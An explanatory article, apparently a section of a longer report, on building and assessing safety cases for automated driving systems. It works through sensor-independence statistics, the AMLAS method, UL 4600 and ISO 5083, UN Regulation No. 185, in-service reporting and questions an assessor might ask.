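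The detection claim is the weakest because it assumes that the camera and lidar fail independently. If they do, both miss 10 pedestrians in a million (0.005 × 0.002), which is within the budget. If the lidar misses a tenth of the people the camera misses, both miss 500 in a million, or 36 times the budget. Cao, Jaber and colleagues measured an even larger overlap of 28%, so an assessor should reject the assumption of independence unless the developer has tested it.

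The developer could test both sensors together, but it would take about 214,000 approaches without a shared miss to show that such misses occur at most 14 times in a million. It could instead add a radar channel, lower the car's speed at night or make a weaker claim.

The argument also holds only if five statistical limits are all correct, one each for the camera, the lidar, planning, the brakes and the intended conditions. If the developer has shown each limit with 95% confidence, it can be only 75% confident that all five hold. To be 95% confident overall, it needs 99% confidence in each.

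### Joining component and whole-vehicle evidence

Suppose the developer also stages 600 night encounters with dummies on a track, and the complete car stops every time. By the 3/n bound, this shows only that the car hits fewer than 5,000 pedestrians per million encounters, which is 250 times the claimed figure.

The track tests are still valuable because they could prove the argument wrong. If the car hit no more than 20 pedestrians in a million encounters, the chance of any collision in 600 runs would be at most about 1.2%. A single collision would therefore be strong evidence of an error, such as a delay between the detector and the planner that no component test measured. This holds only if the staged encounters are no harder than the ones the claim covers.

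Component tests supply the small numbers in such an argument, and whole-vehicle tests check that nothing is missing from it. According to guidance from the University of York, simulation can show how a system reacts to known triggering conditions but is less suited to unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

A tractor maker can build the same kind of argument, but its weak points differ. For example, a detection distance measured in knee-high maize in June would no longer support the claim in August, when the crop is taller. Staged encounters also have to supply more of the evidence, because field hours are scarce.

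### The six stages of AMLAS

The detection claim needs an argument of its own, and AMLAS, the University of York's method, provides a structure for it. Engineers work through six stages alongside development, as Paterson and colleagues explain. For the night-time pedestrian detector, the stages would look like this:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers start from the safety requirements of the whole car and record the detector's role, its surroundings and the hazards it could contribute to.
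2. **Requirements.** They translate "confirm pedestrians by 35 metres" into terms that suit a neural network, such as a miss rate per frame, a limit on position errors and robustness to headlight glare. They must show that a network meeting these requirements would also meet the original one.
3. **Data.** They write requirements for the images, for example that these must include people in dark clothes on wet streets at every relevant distance. AMLAS treats the data as an encoding of the specification that nobody can write out.
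4. **Learning.** They justify the choice of network and the way they trained it.
5. **Verification.** They test the trained network on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. **Deployment.** They check that the detector still meets the car's safety requirements once it runs in the car.

Each stage has its own argument pattern, and engineers often have to return to earlier stages. If they find during verification that the detector misses people under orange street lamps, they may have to change the requirements, collect more images and retrain it.

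The result is a safety case for the component, which becomes part of the case for the whole car. It claims that the detector meets its requirements in a stated context, and the vehicle team has to show that the detector will actually be used in that context. If the team moves the detector from a car to a lorry with its camera 3 metres above the road, the evidence no longer supports the claim, even though the network is unchanged.

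AMLAS sets no pass marks, and developers can fill in every argument pattern and still rely on poor data. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before release, not for generative models. It suits a pedestrian detector better than an end-to-end driving network, for which the second stage would require a definition of safe driving. SACE, companion guidance from the University of York (2022), covers the system around the learned component.

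### UL 4600, ISO/TS 5083 and industry practice

Two voluntary documents, UL 4600 and ISO 5083, cover the safety case for the whole vehicle. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) consider ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for self-driving vehicles and describe how UL 4600 and ISO 5083 address what they lack.

UL 4600 sets out what the argument should cover, including the vehicle, the infrastructure and the company's processes, with its software tools and safety culture. In the night-time example, the argument would extend to street lamps and the people who clean the sensors, which would help an assessor notice that nobody had considered a failed street lamp. ISO/TS 5083 concentrates on design, verification and validation. It adds criteria for acceptable risk and metrics for the complete system, and requires a safety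 case for a specific feature in a specific environment. In the example, it would help the developer justify the limit of 20 in a million.

PlusAI, which develops driverless trucks, has published the framework for its safety case. It arranges claims in tiers, with evidence at the bottom, and groups them under five headings: understand, design, develop, prove and deploy. "Understand" covers the analysis behind the design, and "develop" covers the methods for testing and validation.

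An outsider can use a published framework to check whether an important claim is missing from a safety case. To judge whether the claims are true, they need the evidence, including failed tests, but companies have commercial reasons to keep that evidence private.

### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

Safety cases are now becoming a legal requirement for road vehicles. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, a date that Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, gives for the Global Technical Regulation. The rules consist of two texts that share a technical foundation but differ in legal force, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains:

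| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Those that approve models before sale, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea | A wider group that includes the US, China and Canada |
| Legal force | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals | A template that each country may write into its own law |
| Who reviews the safety case | The approval authority | An assessor, depending on the country |

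Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it covers cars, buses, lorries and two classes of light vehicle, but not tractors.

The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for controlling safety from development until after sale. The draft requires regular independent audits, both internal and external, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the authority checks that the company's safety policy covers its principles, organisation and commitment to safety. An auditor could confirm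 all of this without looking at any camera images, so the audit cannot replace the safety case.

The safety case must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Its evidence comes from simulation, track tests and real-world tests, and the authority may also run its own tests. Paragraph 8.3.2.1.2, quoted in Foretellix's blog post *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, requires assessors to check whether the combined coverage of these three sources is sufficient for the safety case's claims. Real-world testing is one of the three, so Foretellix, which sells coverage software, goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence.

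Developers cannot calculate combined coverage by adding the percentages for each kind of test. If simulation covers 60% of the listed night-time situations and track tests cover 30%, the total could be from 60% to 90%, depending on how much they overlap. Engineers can use the situations covered by both to check the simulator against the real car. A developer should therefore show, for each situation, which kinds of test covered it and why they were enough.

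### What the UN rules ask of learned components

The draft Global Technical Regulation set no quantitative performance requirements and prescribed no technology, as Sidley notes. It therefore contained no maximum miss rate for a pedestrian detector. The manufacturer chooses which component results to present and must justify them in the safety case.

Regulators are still working out how to assess AI. The proposal for a UN working group on the subject, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), states that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing the development of AI features. In October 2026 three countries put forward ideas that bear on component evidence, according to GlobalAutoRegs:

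- Japan proposed a review of the rules for end-to-end systems, because their decisions are hard to see into and to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident.
- The United Kingdom examined whether an authority could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle. This would avoid repeating the same assessment for every model, but the requirements are hard to split and it is unclear who would be legally responsible.
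- The Netherlands proposed an audited management system for AI that would cover data, training, testing and changes. Authorities would then not have to approve each updated model again.

The Dutch idea would suit developers who release software every few weeks, but it relies heavily on their procedures for changing it. A management system would prevent a fault like the one behind Waymo's school-bus recall only if it made engineers retest everything that uses a changed model's output.

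The official guidance on interpreting both texts is still a draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the UN forum may adopt it in March 2027, about two months after No. 185 is due to take effect. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that final proposals for amending the rules are due by January 2029.

China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the US will not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and has proposed a chapter on safety cases.

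### In-service reporting

After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report dangerous events. The draft required prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on serious ones and periodic reports on wider trends, according to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation. The vehicles must also store data about what the driving system did.

These data can show whether the assumptions in the safety case were right, often long before anybody is hurt. In the night-time example, the safety case claims that the camera misses no more than 5 pedestrians in 1,000. Over 10,000 encounters, engineers should find no more than about 50 people whom only the lidar confirmed in time. If they find 200, the claim is false, even if the car braked every time. If both sensors miss somebody, the car records nothing until one of them detects the person, so engineers should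 also count every pedestrian whom the car first confirmed at less than 35 metres.

The European Commission has tested such early-warning measures on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs gives a score of 0.883 for the distance to the vehicle ahead, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on this measure than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Most of the alarms would still be false, because normal driving is so much more common than crashes.

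Critics disagree about what companies should report. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objects that the draft's injury threshold could count somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. It also notes that minor sensor damage can make a driverless car undrivable, so needing a tow is a poor sign of a serious crash. Consumer Reports wants more detail, including whether remote staff were helping and how many miles the fleet drove. Its request for mileage is well founded, because nobody can calculate a crash rate without it.

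### Objections and replies

People writing a safety case can end up confirming what they already believe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. The MAA, Britain's military aviation regulator, now warns of such mistakes in its safety-case manual, and ONR, the nuclear regulator, includes them in its guide for inspectors.

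Defenders of safety cases reply that companies should look for defeaters deliberately. A company can assign a separate team to prove the machine unsafe, and require an answer to every defeater the team finds. But manufacturers have a reason not to write their doubts down. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation fears that US courts could treat internal safety analyses as admissions, and asks for legal protection. Protecting honest analysis could improve safety cases, but it could also hide known dangers from people who were injured.

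Critics also doubt that assessors can challenge a manufacturer that has more experts and all the data. The Alliance says that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity for reviews as deep as the draft envisages, and would prefer audits to approval before sale. Consumer Reports argues, by contrast, that safety cases need independent checks because they would otherwise be "unreviewed self-attestations". The shortage of skilled assessors is real, since the International Transport Forum also finds that the relevant skills are concentrated in private companies. But this is a reason to train assessors, and audits would need skilled people too.

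An assessor can check a sample of the evidence in a safety case rather than all of it, but the assessor, not the manufacturer, has to choose the sample. If 20 of 200 pieces of evidence are flawed, an assessor who examines 20 chosen at random, down to the raw data, has an 89% chance of finding at least one flaw.

Safety cases have no pass mark. Carmakers and Consumer Reports, which otherwise disagree, both complain that nobody has defined how to measure a "competent and careful human driver". A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the phrase and would allow different approaches. Two companies could then set different standards and both gain approval. The argument for this approach is that a safety case at least puts the chosen standard in writing, so an assessor can dispute it.

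Fixed tests would give everyone the same standard. Consumer Reports found that 59% of American adults strongly support, and another 20% somewhat support, a "vision test" to show that a driverless car can detect people and objects as well as a human driver. Such a test would be easy to understand, and a manufacturer could not get a weak car through it with a well-written argument. An EU rule published on EUR-Lex takes a middle course, setting parameters for the traffic scenarios as well as criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept.

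The main argument against fixed tests is that manufacturers can design vehicles to pass them. The International Transport Forum warns of this and recommends updating and randomising the scenarios. A car that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one, because its software may choose a different manoeuvre. A short test also provides little evidence about rare failures. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American vehicle administrators, supports the UN draft's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

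Authorities can use both. They could draw 59 night-time encounters at random from a large pool that the manufacturer has not seen. If a car passed them all, they could be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 5% of the pool. That would expose a poor car with few tests, but showing that a car meets a limit of 20 in a million would still require the longer argument of a safety case.

### Questions for an assessor

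1. Which machine, software version and operating conditions does the case cover? For a tractor, the answer should also name the crops, their height and the implements.
2. Where did the safety target come from, and would the machine still meet it if people entered its path ten times as often as the developer estimated?
3. Which assumption would do the most damage if it were false, and who has tried to disprove it?
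4. Did the developers ever see the images used for the final detector test? Ask for the list of misses in each situation as well as the scores.
5. How well did offline results predict closed-loop failures on this machine, and how many unsafe versions passed offline?
6. How often did the main and backup channels miss the same person, and did the test include conditions likely to affect both?
7. How could the machine hurt somebody while every component meets its requirements?
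8. Did any simulated, track or field result contradict the argument, and what did the developer change as a result?
9. Which evidence comes from an earlier software version, and why does it still apply?
10. Which field measurement would make the company restrict or stop its machines, at what value, and who has the authority to do it?
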